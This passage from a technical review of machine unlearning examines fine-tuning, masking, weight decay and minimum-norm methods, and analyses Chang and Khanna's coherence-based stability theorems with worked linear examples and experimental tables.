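Ding and colleagues' theorem on fine-tuning covers both the case where the retained and forgotten inputs have no features in common, as in the two-parameter model, and the case where they share some. In both cases, the fine-tuned model has zero loss on the retained and forgotten examples, while the retrained model generally has a positive loss on the forgotten ones. This holds even if fine-tuning uses only part of the retain set.

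A linear model with three weights shows the effect of a feature shared by the retained and forgotten inputs. Let the retained input be (1, 1, 0) and the forgotten input (0, 1, 1), with a target of 2 for both. Training from zero on both examples gives the weights (2/3, 4/3, 2/3), while training from zero on the retained example alone gives (1, 1, 0), which predicts 1 for the forgotten example. Fine-tuning the original model on the retained example leaves its weights unchanged because it already fits that example, so it still predicts 2 for the forgotten one.

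Ding and colleagues propose masking, which means setting the weights that only the forget set uses to zero before fine-tuning. In the two-parameter model this sets $b$ to 0, which is exactly right. In the three-weight model it gives (2/3, 4/3, 0), which still fits the retained example, so fine-tuning makes no further changes. The prediction for the forgotten example is now 4/3 instead of 1, because the forget set also affected the shared weight. Ding and colleagues treat the remaining difference as negligible, but in this example it is a third of the original gap. They recommend keeping shared weights because fine-tuning would otherwise have to relearn them, and a run on only part of the retain set might not do so.

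Because the weights of a real network aren't labelled by dataset, Ding and colleagues' method uses gradients to choose which weights to train. It computes the gradient of the retain loss with respect to each weight of the original model, freezes the weights with large gradients and trains the others. If the original model fitted the training data exactly, all these gradients would be zero and couldn't be used to choose between weights, so the method depends on the fit being slightly imperfect.

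One experiment tested the removal of randomly chosen examples from CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes. The retrained model got 24.8% of the forget set wrong, the fine-tuned model 0.1% and the masked model 23.5%. Masking came close to retraining on this measure, but accuracy on new pictures was 69.2% after masking and 74.6% after retraining. A membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether an example was in the training data, gave scores of about 50 for the retrained model, 6 for the fine-tuned one and 69 for the masked one, so masking overshot the retrained model's score and plain fine-tuning fell well short of it.

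This comparison also changes more than the masking. The masked method trains on the forget set with random wrong labels, while plain fine-tuning doesn't use the forget set. Some of the improvement may come from the wrong labels, which aren't part of the theorem about masking.

### A stricter definition of the target

Block and colleagues argue that minimising the retain loss isn't enough for unlearning, even if training on the retain set alone could have produced the same model, because the original model also minimises that loss. In a linear model trained from zero, the original parameters are a combination of all the input vectors, including those to be forgotten, so they can reveal information that the retain set doesn't contain.

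Block and colleagues also prove that a large family of updates fails at an interpolating model. The family includes descent on the retain set, ascent on the forget set, versions of both that rescale the gradient by the curvature, and any of these with zero-mean noise added. Every gradient is zero at such a model, so only the noise changes it. But the theorem covers a single update computed at the original model, so it is weaker evidence about long runs. Once noise has moved the model off the exact fit, the next gradients may not be zero. This is why descent-ascent could escape in the two-parameter model after a small nudge to $b$.

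Their replacement definition adds a tie-breaker. Among all the parameter settings that minimise the retain loss, the target is the one with the lowest complexity:

$$\theta_r = \arg\min_\theta R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to } \theta \text{ minimising the retain loss}.$$

The measure $R$ can be the length of the parameter vector. In the two-parameter model, (1, 0) is the shortest vector that fits the retained example, so it is the only correct answer. This definition agrees with retraining for linear models trained from zero, but generally not for deep networks, because ordinary training from random weights doesn't minimise the length of the parameter vector. A developer who adopts the definition assumes that retraining would also have minimised $R$.

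To reach this target, Block and colleagues use the gradients of the model's outputs, which don't vanish when the loss gradients do. They look for a change $\Delta$ that solves

$$\min_\Delta \|\theta + \Delta\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } \nabla f(\theta, x)\cdot\Delta = 0 \text{ for every retained } x,$$

where $f(\theta, x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, and $\lambda$ limits the size of the change. The solution multiplies the part of $\theta$ perpendicular to the output gradients by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and leaves the rest alone. In other words, it is weight decay confined to the directions that don't affect retained predictions. With $\lambda = 0$, one step takes the two-parameter model from (1, 1) to (1, 0). It also takes the three-weight model to (1, 1, 0), which masking couldn't do.

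A network's outputs aren't linear in its parameters, so holding the gradients' directions fixed preserves the predictions only approximately. The full algorithm, MinNorm-OG, therefore alternates this step with ordinary descent on the retain set. It applies the constraint to a sample of each batch to save computation.

The guarantees weaken as the models get more realistic. The step gives the exact target for linear models, and also for networks of several linear layers if the penalty keeps all layers but the first fixed. For a network with one nonlinear hidden layer, Block and colleagues show only that the result fits the retain set with no more active neurons than there are retained examples. They argue that the network shows no trace of the forget set after the unused neurons are pruned. That seems too strong, since the surviving neurons keep incoming weights that the forget set helped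 determine.

### Weight decay and noise as a reply

Defenders of the first view can reply that developers rarely train without regularisation, and that even a little weight decay breaks the tie between minima. In the two-parameter model, weight decay brings $b$ to the retrained value, but slowly. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0001, where $\lambda$ is now the decay strength, $b$ halves about every 6,930 steps and is still 0.95 after 500 steps.

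The distance that decay has to cover doesn't shrink when the penalty does. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive the exact difference between the retrained and the original model for linear regression with a squared penalty. On any set of inputs $X_a$, the predictions differ by

$$\frac{1}{n}\,X_a H_r^{-1} X_f^{\top} e.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in the full dataset, $X_f$ contains the forgotten inputs, $H_r$ is the Hessian of the retain loss including the penalty, and $e$ is the original model's error on the forget set.

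In the two-parameter model with a penalty of 0.01, training on both examples gives $b = 0.98$, an error of about −0.02. The retain loss has a curvature of only 0.01 along $b$. The formula multiplies the error by the inverse of this curvature, 100, and divides by the number of examples, 2. The resulting change of −0.98 takes $b$ to 0. The error therefore contains enough information for a method that inverts the Hessian to make the move in one step, whereas gradient descent needs thousands.

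Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, apply the same reasoning to language models. They study AdamW, a common optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Each past update remains in the current parameters with a weight equal to the product of $1 - \gamma_i\lambda$ over all later steps, where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$. This weight falls below a chosen $\epsilon$ after

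$$T \ge \frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{\lambda\,\gamma_{\text{avg}}}$$

steps, with $\gamma_{\text{avg}}$ the average learning rate over them. By this estimate, the updates from the first 40% of training had faded to almost nothing by the end for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, assuming a decay strength of 0.1, the same was true of the first 10%.

As Bordt and colleagues note, this calculation covers only an update's direct contribution. Early data also affect every later update by changing the path of training. This indirect effect makes no difference in the two-parameter model, because the updates to $a$ don't depend on $b$. A network may be more like the k-means example, where the outlier's direct effect has gone but the grouping it caused remains.

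Stronger decay works faster but distorts what the model should keep. At a learning rate of 0.1, a decay strength of 1 halves $b$ in about seven steps, but $a$ then settles at 0.5 instead of 1. The developer could decay strongly for a while and then let the model recover, but taken far enough, this shrinks every weight to zero, and the recovery is retraining from scratch. The retraining used for comparison also has to include decay, because without it $b$ stays at its random starting value instead of going to zero.

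Adding noise at every step also restores a single limit, a stationary distribution, but the trained parameters then vary from run to run. Suppose the two-parameter model trains with the noisy rule that Chien and colleagues use, at a learning rate of 0.1, a noise strength $\sigma^2$ of 0.01 and a decay strength of 0.01. After long training, $a$ varies with a standard deviation of about 0.1 and $b$ with a standard deviation of about 1. The forget set's contribution to $b$ was also 1, so it was no larger than the ordinary difference between two retrained models. But $b$ is nearly random in those models, and so are their predictions for any new input that depends on it. Without decay or a bounded region, the noise wouldn't produce a stationary distribution, because the spread of $b$ across runs would keep growing, and its average would stay at 1.

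### Experiments that vary the length of training

Block and colleagues tested how the length of further training affects a small network. The points to be retained followed a sine curve, and the points to be forgotten all had the value 1.5. They measured the network's largest deviation from the sine curve over the input range. The table gives the median of 20 runs. An epoch is one pass over the data.

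| Method | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent on the retain set | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| The same with a squared penalty | 3.38 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| The same with noise | 3.63 | 2.54 | 1.35 |
| Descent-ascent | 3.70 | 1.81 | 2.29 |
| Ascent on the forget set alone | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

Plain descent moved the model, so the original wasn't at an exact minimum of the retain loss. But the last 900 epochs improved the score by only about 15%. The penalty and the noise both helped in the long run, as the first view predicts, though runs varied enough for the results to overlap. Descent-ascent got better and then worse. None of the scores is good, since a model that always predicted zero would score 1. But the measure is harsh because it uses only the worst point, and it compares each model with the sine curve rather than with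 a retrained network.

In a second test, the original and retrained models learned different ways to solve the same task. The images showed the digits 0 and 1, each in its own colour in the retain set but with mismatched colours in the forget set. A model trained on both sets has to recognise shapes, but one trained on the retain set alone learns to use colour, which is easier. Both rules fit the retain set perfectly.

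Given access to a tenth of the retain set, plain descent produced models that labelled 73% of the images by colour after both five and ten epochs. With a squared penalty, the figure rose from 73% to 92%. MinNorm-OG reached 100% within five epochs, and descent-ascent within eight. These are medians of only five runs, but the difference between plain and penalised descent is consistent with the tie between minima.

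Liu, Sun and Zhang (2026) measured distances to retraining in a study of electric-vehicle charging, *What Graph Unlearning Cannot Erase*. Their networks locate cyberattacks on charging stations from the stations' charging power and the voltages across the local grid. When a station's operator withdraws its power data, the developer sets those inputs to zero in every training example and trains further, so the forget set consists of input features rather than whole examples. The table shows F1 scores for attacks on the withdrawn stations in two simulated grids, with 37 and 132 connection points. F1 penalises both missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

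| Training after withdrawal | Small grid, one station | Small grid, all stations | Larger grid, one station | Larger grid, all stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.637 |
| 10 epochs | 0.682 | 0.721 | 0.689 | 0.655 |
| 25 epochs | 0.749 | 0.747 | 0.716 | 0.678 |
| 50 epochs | 0.804 | 0.781 | 0.749 | 0.705 |
| 100 epochs | 0.831 | 0.807 | 0.780 | 0.739 |
| To convergence | 0.838 | 0.829 | 0.792 | 0.789 |
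| Retraining from scratch | 0.832 | 0.826 | 0.795 | 0.782 |

Fine-tuning seemed barely to work after 10 epochs, but at convergence it was about as good as retraining. When every station withdrew, though, convergence took 79% and 95% as many epochs as retraining on the two grids, so fine-tuning saved little. For one station, 100 epochs of fine-tuning came close to retraining in 29% of the time on the small grid and 23% on the larger one.

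Fine-tuning could change these networks because withdrawing the power data broke the fit. The original model scored about 0.98 with those data, but without them it fit its own training set poorly and had large gradients. The study therefore shows how long further training takes when the gradients don't vanish. It also measures how well the network learns to find attacks from voltages, not whether the power data still influence it. On a third grid with 4,876 connection points, the converged model scored slightly higher than the retrained one when all seven stations withdrew (0.604 against 0.586). Both runs followed the same procedure from different starting points, and Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to a residue of the original model.

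An experiment can detect this kind of residue only if its reference model is trained from scratch. In their tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues obtain the "retrained" model by training the original model further on the retain set. If starting from the original model leaves a lasting trace, both the unlearned model and the reference will contain it, so comparing them won't reveal it.

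Language models can be used to test what happens when the retained data keep changing. Bordt and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters and inserted benchmark questions, some as many as 144 times, during one early stretch of training. They then compared its accuracy on those questions and on similar ones it had never seen. After another 2.5 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), the model still did better on the inserted questions. After 12.5 billion, the difference had disappeared. In OLMo-7B, inserting questions four times raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, and 25,000 further training steps removed 87% of that gain.

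The kind of data mattered as well as the amount. When Bordt and colleagues had the small model repeat the same 100 million tokens instead of reading new text, the advantage on the inserted questions levelled off above zero. This is consistent with the vanishing-gradient argument, since a model can come to fit a fixed set of text closely, whereas new text keeps producing gradients. Developers with a fixed retain set are in the worse position. Forgetting was also much faster with stronger weight decay, over about 120 steps at the strongest setting tested and 62,500 at the weakest. It was always faster than the decay formula predicted, and it occurred even without weight decay.

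In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the loss on an individual batch during a single training run fell until about 25 steps after the model saw it, then slowly rose towards the level of a model trained without it. But matching that model's loss or accuracy doesn't prove that the data's influence has gone. According to *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), memorised examples that a network now gets wrong can remain easier targets for membership inference than ordinary examples. Bordt and colleagues also caution against applying their results to privacy, because a model may forget a random string or a personal identifier differently from a benchmark question.

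## The case that the geometry of the data decides

Zero gradients hold a fully fitted model in place only at the exact minimum, and in practice rounding errors, batch noise or a slightly imperfect fit leave the parameters a little way off. Further steps of descent-ascent can either shrink this displacement, returning the model to its original solution, or enlarge it, moving the model away. Chang and Khanna argue that the geometry of the data determines which happens. If retained and forgotten examples curve the loss in the same directions, descent on the retained examples largely cancels ascent on the forgotten ones, and unlearning is difficult. If they curve it in different directions, the descent does not counteract the ascent, and the model moves away from its original solution.

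Small linear models support the general idea that the geometry of the data decides the outcome. They give less support to the measure of alignment in Chang and Khanna's theorems, because two datasets with the same value of that measure can have opposite outcomes.

### Stability in ordinary training

Researchers first used linear stability to explain why SGD ends at some minima and not at others. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) notes that every global minimum of an over-parametrised model is a fixed point of SGD, but the minima differ in stability. Near a minimum the loss is approximately quadratic, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature $c$ by $1 - \eta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $c$ is above $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum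 by more than the last.

Small batches can make a minimum unstable even when its average curvature is well below that limit. Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, showed that stability depends on both sharpness (the overall curvature) and non-uniformity (how unevenly the examples share it). Suppose ten examples each have curvature 1 in some direction and the learning rate is 0.5. A step on any batch then halves the displacement from the minimum. Now suppose one example has curvature 10 and the other nine have none. The average is still 1, so a full-batch step still halves the displacement. But with batches of one, each step has a 90% chance of leaving the displacement unchanged and a 10% chance of multiplying it by −4. The expected squared displacement therefore grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5 at every step.

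Deciding exactly when such random products diverge is computationally intractable for general symmetric matrices. Dexter, Ocejo and colleagues (2024), in *A Precise Characterization of SGD Stability Using Loss Surface Geometry*, therefore looked for a summary of the geometry that would be enough to predict instability. They take the Hessian $H_i$ of each example's loss at the minimum and build a matrix with one row and one column per example:

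$$S_{ij} = \|H_i^{1/2} H_j^{1/2}\|_F = \sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(H_i H_j)}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a linear model with squared error, $S_{ij}$ is just the size of the dot product between the inputs of examples $i$ and $j$. Coherence is the largest eigenvalue of $S$ divided by the largest curvature of any single example:

$$\sigma = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(S)}{\max_i \lambda_{\max}(H_i)}.$$

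If each of $n$ examples curves the loss in only one direction, and it is the same direction with the same strength, $\sigma$ equals $n$. If all the directions are orthogonal, $\sigma$ is 1. The earlier three-weight model, with inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), falls halfway between, at 1.5. (Both papers contain a slip here. Dexter and colleagues give $\sqrt{n}$ for identical examples, though their definition yields $n$. Chang and Khanna write at one point that a value near 1 means close alignment, which reverses the definition.)

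Dexter and colleagues prove that SGD with batch size $B$ leaves a minimum if the largest curvature of the average Hessian exceeds either $2/\eta$ or

$$\frac{\sigma}{\eta}\left(\frac{n}{B}-1\right)^{-1/2}.$$

With 100 examples, batches of 5 and a learning rate of 0.5, the full-batch limit is 4. The noise limit is 0.46 for orthogonal examples and 46 for fully aligned ones, so only the full-batch limit matters when the examples are fully aligned. The difference comes from sampling. When an orthogonal example is in the batch, the step along its direction is 20 times as large as in full-batch training, and otherwise there is no step in that direction. Aligned examples are interchangeable, so every batch produces nearly the same step.

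This condition is sufficient for instability but not necessary. In the orthogonal case, direct calculation gives a true limit of 0.2. Mulayoff (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, and concluded that even at moderate batch sizes the limit for SGD is very close to the full-batch one. That can't hold for every dataset, since 0.2 is a twentieth of the full-batch limit of 4. But if it holds for typical networks, sampling noise will seldom drive a model away from its minimum, and the average step will matter more. This matters for unlearning because Chang and Khanna's theorem depends entirely on the noise.

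### Descent-ascent near the original minimum

Chang and Khanna had already used coherence to compare SGD with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flat minima, in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025). To apply it to unlearning, they place the original minimum at zero and assume that every example's gradient vanishes there. Close by, the gradient of example $i$ is then its curvature times the displacement, $H_i w$. Substituting this into the descent-ascent update gives $w_{k+1} = J_k w_k$, where

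$$J_k = I - \frac{\eta(1-\alpha)}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{retain batch}} H_i + \frac{\eta\alpha}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{forget batch}} H_i .$$

The matrix $J_k$ is random because each example enters its batch independently, with probability $B/n_r$ for the $n_r$ retained examples and $B/n_f$ for the $n_f$ forgotten ones.

After $k$ steps, the displacement is the starting displacement multiplied by $k$ such matrices. Chang and Khanna start from a small random displacement, equally likely to point in any direction. Under their escape standard, the minimum is unstable if the expected value of $\|w_k\|^2$ grows without limit, and stable if it stays bounded.

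The expected effect of one step has two parts. Write $H_R$ and $H_F$ for the average Hessians of the retain and forget sets, and $J = I - \eta(1-\alpha)H_R + \eta\alpha H_F$ for the average of $J_k$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_k^{\top} J_k] = J^2 + C_r\sum_{r} H_r^2 + C_f\sum_{f} H_f^2,$$

with

$$C_r = \frac{\eta^2(1-\alpha)^2}{n_r}\left(\frac1B-\frac1{n_r}\right), \qquad C_f = \frac{\eta^2\alpha^2}{n_f}\left(\frac1B-\frac1{n_f}\right).$$

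Full-batch training would produce only the $J^2$ term. The other two terms come from sampling and disappear when each batch contains its whole set. Since they consist of squares, they can only add to the displacement.

Over many steps the sampling noise compounds. Chang and Khanna follow it with a sequence of matrices that starts at $N_0 = I$ and continues with

$$N_k = C_r \sum_r H_r N_{k-1} H_r + C_f \sum_f H_f N_{k-1} H_f.$$

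The expected squared displacement after $k$ steps is provably at least the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $J^{2k} + N_k$. If the trace of $N_k$ grows without limit, the model escapes. Working out $N_k$ directly is hard because it mixes the retained and forgotten Hessians, so the proof extends coherence to pairs of examples, one retained and one forgotten.

For a retained example $r$ and a forgotten example $f$, the combined Hessian is

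$$D_{rf} = \frac{\sqrt{C_r}\,H_r + \sqrt{C_f}\,H_f}{\sqrt{C_r}+\sqrt{C_f}}.$$

The average of $D_{rf}$ over all pairs is the mix-Hessian $D$, which simplifies to $D = (1-\alpha)H_R + \alpha H_F$ when the two sets are the same size. The coherence of unlearning is defined as before, but over pairs instead of examples, so the matrix $S$ now has $n_r n_f$ rows.

Counting pairs changes the scale of coherence. With 50 retained and 50 forgotten examples, there are 2,500 pairs, so full alignment gives a coherence of 2,500. The minimum is 50 rather than 1, because each retained example belongs to 50 pairs that all share its curvature. Chang and Khanna say their definition reduces to the ordinary one when $\alpha$ is zero, but the coherence it gives is then $n_f$ times as large.

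### The two theorems

Theorem 3.6 gives a condition for escape. The expected squared displacement grows without limit if

$$\lambda_{\max}(D) \ge \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{n_r n_f\left(\sqrt{C_r}+\sqrt{C_f}\right)}.$$

Higher coherence raises the curvature that escape requires, while smaller batches lower it by increasing $C_r$ and $C_f$. Suppose each set has 50 examples, the largest mix-Hessian curvature is 2 and the learning rate is 0.5. Because the sets are equal in size, $\alpha$ cancels. With batches of 5, the theorem guarantees escape only for coherence up to about 106, near the bottom of the possible range of 50 to 2,500. With batches of 25, the limit falls to about 35, which is below that range, so the theorem does not guarantee escape for any dataset of this size.

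Theorem 3.7 is meant to show that this condition is nearly as good as any condition of its kind could be. According to its proof, if

$$\lambda_{\max}(D) \le \frac{2\sigma\,C'_r}{\eta\,(1-\alpha)\left[\sigma+n_f\left(\frac{n_r}{B}-1\right)\right]}, \qquad C'_r=\frac{\sqrt{C_r}}{\sqrt{C_r}+\sqrt{C_f}},$$

then some dataset exists with this curvature and coherence for which the displacement shrinks to zero. The theorem as printed has $C'_r$ in the denominator and lacks the factor $1-\alpha$. For sets of equal size, the printed limit is too high by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.43 at $\alpha = 0.3$ and grows without bound as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The proof supports only the stricter version.

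In the worked example, the stricter version provides a dataset that stays in the model for any coherence of at least 450 at batch size 5, or at least 50 at batch size 25. Neither theorem applies at batch size 5 when the coherence is between 106 and 450. Chang and Khanna call their threshold tight up to constant factors, but the gap widens as batches shrink relative to the data. With 50,000 examples in each set and batches of 100, the two limits on curvature differ by a factor of about 16 even at the lowest possible coherence. Dexter and colleagues are more cautious about their own pair of theorems, claiming near-optimality only when $\sigma$ and $n/B$ stay bounded. They say their result leaves room for improvement when batches are much smaller than the dataset, as they usually are.

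The dataset in the proof of Theorem 3.7 raises a more serious problem. Chang and Khanna give a number of retained examples the same curvature in a single direction and set every other Hessian to zero, including those of all the forgotten examples. Ascent on the forget set then has no effect, so the procedure reduces to ordinary descent on the retain set. The proof shows that a minimum can be stable at the stated coherence, but it can't show that aligned retained examples keep a model at a minimum despite ascent.

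Exchanging the roles of the two sets in this construction shows what coherence misses. Take 50 retained and 50 forgotten examples, batches of 25, a learning rate of 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.5$. One retained example has curvature 100 in some direction, and all other Hessians are zero. Half of the batches contain that example, and in those steps the displacement is multiplied by

$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times \frac{100}{25} = 0.$$

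The expected squared displacement therefore halves at every step, and the model resists unlearning. If a forgotten example has the curvature instead, half of the steps double the displacement, and its expected square grows by a factor of 2.5 at every step. In both cases, the mix-Hessian's largest curvature is 1 and the coherence is 50.

This doesn't contradict either theorem, since Theorem 3.6 would need a curvature of at least 2.83 here and Theorem 3.7 guarantees only that some stable dataset exists. But these quantities can't determine the outcome for a particular dataset. The retained and forgotten Hessians both enter $D$ with a plus sign and $N_k$ through squares, so neither quantity depends on whether the method descends or ascends on each set. Theorem 3.6 would hold unchanged for a method that lowered the loss on both sets, with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The cancellation between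 ascent and descent in Chang and Khanna's explanation occurs in the average matrix $J$, which the proof of Theorem 3.6 drops.

### Escape without noise

If the average matrix $J$ enlarges a displacement, descent-ascent escapes at every batch size, because the expected square of a random quantity is never smaller than the square of its expectation. This happens whenever, in some direction, $\alpha$ times the forget set's curvature exceeds $(1-\alpha)$ times the retain set's. At $\alpha = 0.3$, it is enough for the forget set to be more than about 2.3 times as curved as the retain set in one direction.

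The two-parameter model escapes in this way. At a learning rate of 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.3$, the factor of $1 + \eta\alpha$ enlarges any displacement in $b$ by 3% a step, or a thousandfold in 234 steps. Each set has one example, which every batch contains, so there is no sampling noise and $C_r$ and $C_f$ are both zero. Theorem 3.6 therefore requires infinite curvature and doesn't detect the escape.

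Alignment between the sets slows this kind of escape. The table below uses a linear model with one retained and one forgotten example, each with an input of length 1, and the same learning rate and $\alpha$. The cosine of the angle between the inputs is 0 when they are orthogonal and 1 when they coincide. The table gives the ordinary coherence of the two examples together.

| Cosine between the inputs | Coherence | Fastest growth per step | Steps to grow a thousandfold |
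|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0% | 234 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.4% | 286 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.83% | 839 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.10% | 6,784 |
| 1 | 2 | none | never |

Chang and Khanna are right that alignment makes a model harder to move, but unless the alignment is perfect, it only delays escape. They ask about the limit of infinite training, whereas in this model the delay matters only in finite runs. A developer who stopped after 300 steps would conclude that the forget example with a cosine of 0.5 can be removed and the one with 0.99 cannot.

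The same reasoning applies to any linear model that fits all its data. If a forgotten input is not a linear combination of the retained ones, the parameters can move in a direction that changes its prediction without changing any retained prediction. The retain loss has no curvature in that direction, so descent-ascent escapes along it for any $\alpha$ above zero. This is usually the case when the model has more parameters than training examples.

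If every forgotten input is a combination of the retained ones, resistance to the average step becomes possible, but there is nothing to remove. The retained examples already fix the predictions on the forgotten ones, and retraining from zero would give back the original model. Resistance in such a model is therefore a sign that unlearning is unnecessary, and escaping would move the model away from the retrained solution. Deep networks may behave differently, since their retrained solution can lie far outside the region where a linear approximation holds, but the example shows that stability is not always a failure.

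### The synthetic test

Chang and Khanna check their theorems on artificial quadratic losses, using a design from Dexter and colleagues, who ran it with a single set of 100 examples. SGD diverged wherever the instability theorem predicted it would and remained stable wherever the companion theorem's construction guaranteed it. The true boundary between divergence and stability lay between these two regions.

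For unlearning, Chang and Khanna use 50 retained and 50 forgotten examples with $\alpha = 0.1$. Within each set, $Q$ examples share one direction of curvature and the others each have their own. Every example has curvature $100/Q$, so changing $Q$ changes the coherence but keeps the largest curvature of the average at 2. For each combination of coherence and batch size, they start from random parameters and run 1,000 updates. They count a run as diverging if the parameter vector grows at least a thousandfold, and classify the combination by the majority of ten runs, though the appendix mentions five. They report that both theoretical limits follow the observed boundary closely, particularly for batches of 10 or more.

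The retain and forget sets have identical Hessians in this test. With $\alpha = 0.1$, descent is nine times as strong as ascent in every curved direction, so the average step always moves the model back towards the minimum. Chang and Khanna chose these settings so that any divergence would come from sampling noise, which is reasonable for checking a theorem about noise. But the test leaves out forget examples with directions that the retain set doesn't share, where ascent works without help from noise. The minimum being tested for stability also minimises the retain loss in every direction the forget set affects, so the runs counted as escaping have moved away from the right answer.

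The test also scores the theorem by what most runs do, although the theorem is about the average over all runs, which a few extreme runs can dominate. Suppose two examples have curvatures of 1 and 5 in the same direction, and each step uses one of them at random with a learning rate of 0.5. Each step then multiplies the displacement by either 0.5 or −1.5. The expected squared displacement grows by 25% a step, to about 5 billion times its original value after 100 steps. But a run that draws each example 50 times ends with a displacement about 0.0000006 times its original size. By Chang and Khanna's definition the model has escaped, although a typical run has returned to the original solution.

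Other researchers define stability by probability rather than by an average. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), for example, calls a minimum stable if SGD has a positive probability of converging arbitrarily close to it from a non-negligible set of starting points. This kind of definition seems more relevant to a developer with one model to fix, though an average is much easier to calculate.

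### How the theory reads existing methods

Chang and Khanna use coherence to explain why some unlearning methods work better than others. They offer these explanations as interpretation and report no coherence measurements for those methods.

The simplest method is ascent on the forget set alone, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. Chang and Khanna say that it often fails because a coherent forget set produces too little randomness for the model to leave its minimum. In their own equations, however, setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the descent term, so $J_k$ can only enlarge a displacement or leave it unchanged, and nothing brings the model back. They add that a small learning rate can make divergence slow. Block and colleagues' sine-curve test supports this, since pure ascent was still close to plain descent after 10 epochs and its error exploded only later.

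Another common approach trains the model on the forget set with random labels. Chang and Khanna argue that random labels make the forgotten examples' gradients uncorrelated, which lowers coherence and helps the model escape. But coherence depends on Hessians, and for a linear model with squared error, an example's Hessian depends only on its input, so new labels change the gradients but not the coherence. If the forget example in the two-parameter model gets a new target of 0, its gradient at $b = 1$ rises from 0 to 1, and ordinary descent takes $b$ to 0. The original solution is no longer a minimum for the relabelled data, so whether it was stable doesn't matter. In a deep network, the labels can also affect curvature, but the gradients change from the first step.

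Their account best fits methods that update only the weights or directions most responsible for the forget set. Chang and Khanna treat this as projecting the Hessians of the forget and retain sets onto different subspaces, which reduces the overlap between them. This works as they describe in the linear model. If ascent acts only in directions where the retain set has little curvature, descent barely opposes it and the retained predictions barely change. Finding such directions is the practical problem. For instance, the masking method of Ding and colleagues relies on gradients that would all be zero if the original model fitted its data exactly.

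### The defence of the assumptions

Chang and Khanna devote much of their appendix to defending the theory's simplifications. They argue that the quadratic approximation has explained other features of training, that the measured loss near well-trained minima is smooth and close to quadratic, and that unlearning starts from such a minimum. They also point out that earlier theories of unlearning rely on linear or quadratic models too, since nobody can analyse a deep network exactly.

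This is a good defence of using the approximation to study whether a model begins to leave, but a weaker defence of a theory about what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity. A displacement of 0.01 that grows a thousandfold ends at 10, where the curvature may not resemble the curvature at the start. The theory's criterion for success is unlimited growth, which can only happen outside the region where the approximation is accurate.

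They defend the assumption that every example's gradient is zero by pointing to evidence that large networks can fit all their training labels. But Dexter and colleagues note that linear stability isn't meaningful for perfectly fitted data under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, because that loss keeps falling as the weights grow and so has no minimum at any finite point. Label smoothing, which mixes a little of the wrong labels into each target, restores a finite minimum. Without it, training stops before the gradients reach zero, so gradient ascent can change the weights from the first step, whether or not the solution is stable. Weight decay also leaves nonzero gradients, since it holds the model slightly short of an exact fit.

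The theory also assumes plain SGD, whereas many developers train with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds that the effect of momentum depends on the batch size. When sampling noise dominates, momentum of strength $\beta$ acts like plain SGD with a learning rate of $\eta/(1-\beta)$, which is ten times the nominal rate at $\beta = 0.9$. For large batches, momentum instead raises the curvature at which training becomes unstable, from $2/\eta$ to $2(1+\beta)/\eta$. These results concern ordinary training, but if something similar holds for descent-ascent, whether a given model and dataset resist unlearning could depend on the optimiser.

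Chang and Khanna accept that computing a Hessian for every example is impractical for large models. They suggest estimating coherence layer by layer or on a small batch, and compare it with other quantities, such as the Fisher information matrix, that began as theoretical tools and later gained practical approximations. The task is harder still because the coherence matrix has a row for each pair, and there are 225 million pairs when the forget set is a tenth of CIFAR-10. Dexter and colleagues listed measuring ordinary coherence in realistic networks as an open problem. Chang and Khanna's tests on image classifiers give only indirect evidence about coherence, because they vary how much the models memorise and measure the loss on the forget set.

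Without such measurements, it is hard to say how much of the difficulty of unlearning in real models comes from coherence. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Understanding Unlearning Difficulty* that unlearning success in language models varies considerably between examples, and they look for the cause in circuits, the internal pathways a model uses to produce an answer. The coherence and circuit explanations may overlap, since the Hessians depend on the trained model as well as the data.

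Finally, a linear update can only stay near the original solution or move away forever, because it has no other minimum to settle in, whereas a network has many. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment on FashionMNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing, in which full-batch gradient descent trained a network almost to completion and SGD then continued the training on all the same data. The minimum the network had been approaching was unstable for SGD, so the network left it, as linear stability predicts, and settled in a different global minimum with a slightly lower error on new pictures.

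## Whether leaving the old solution removes the data

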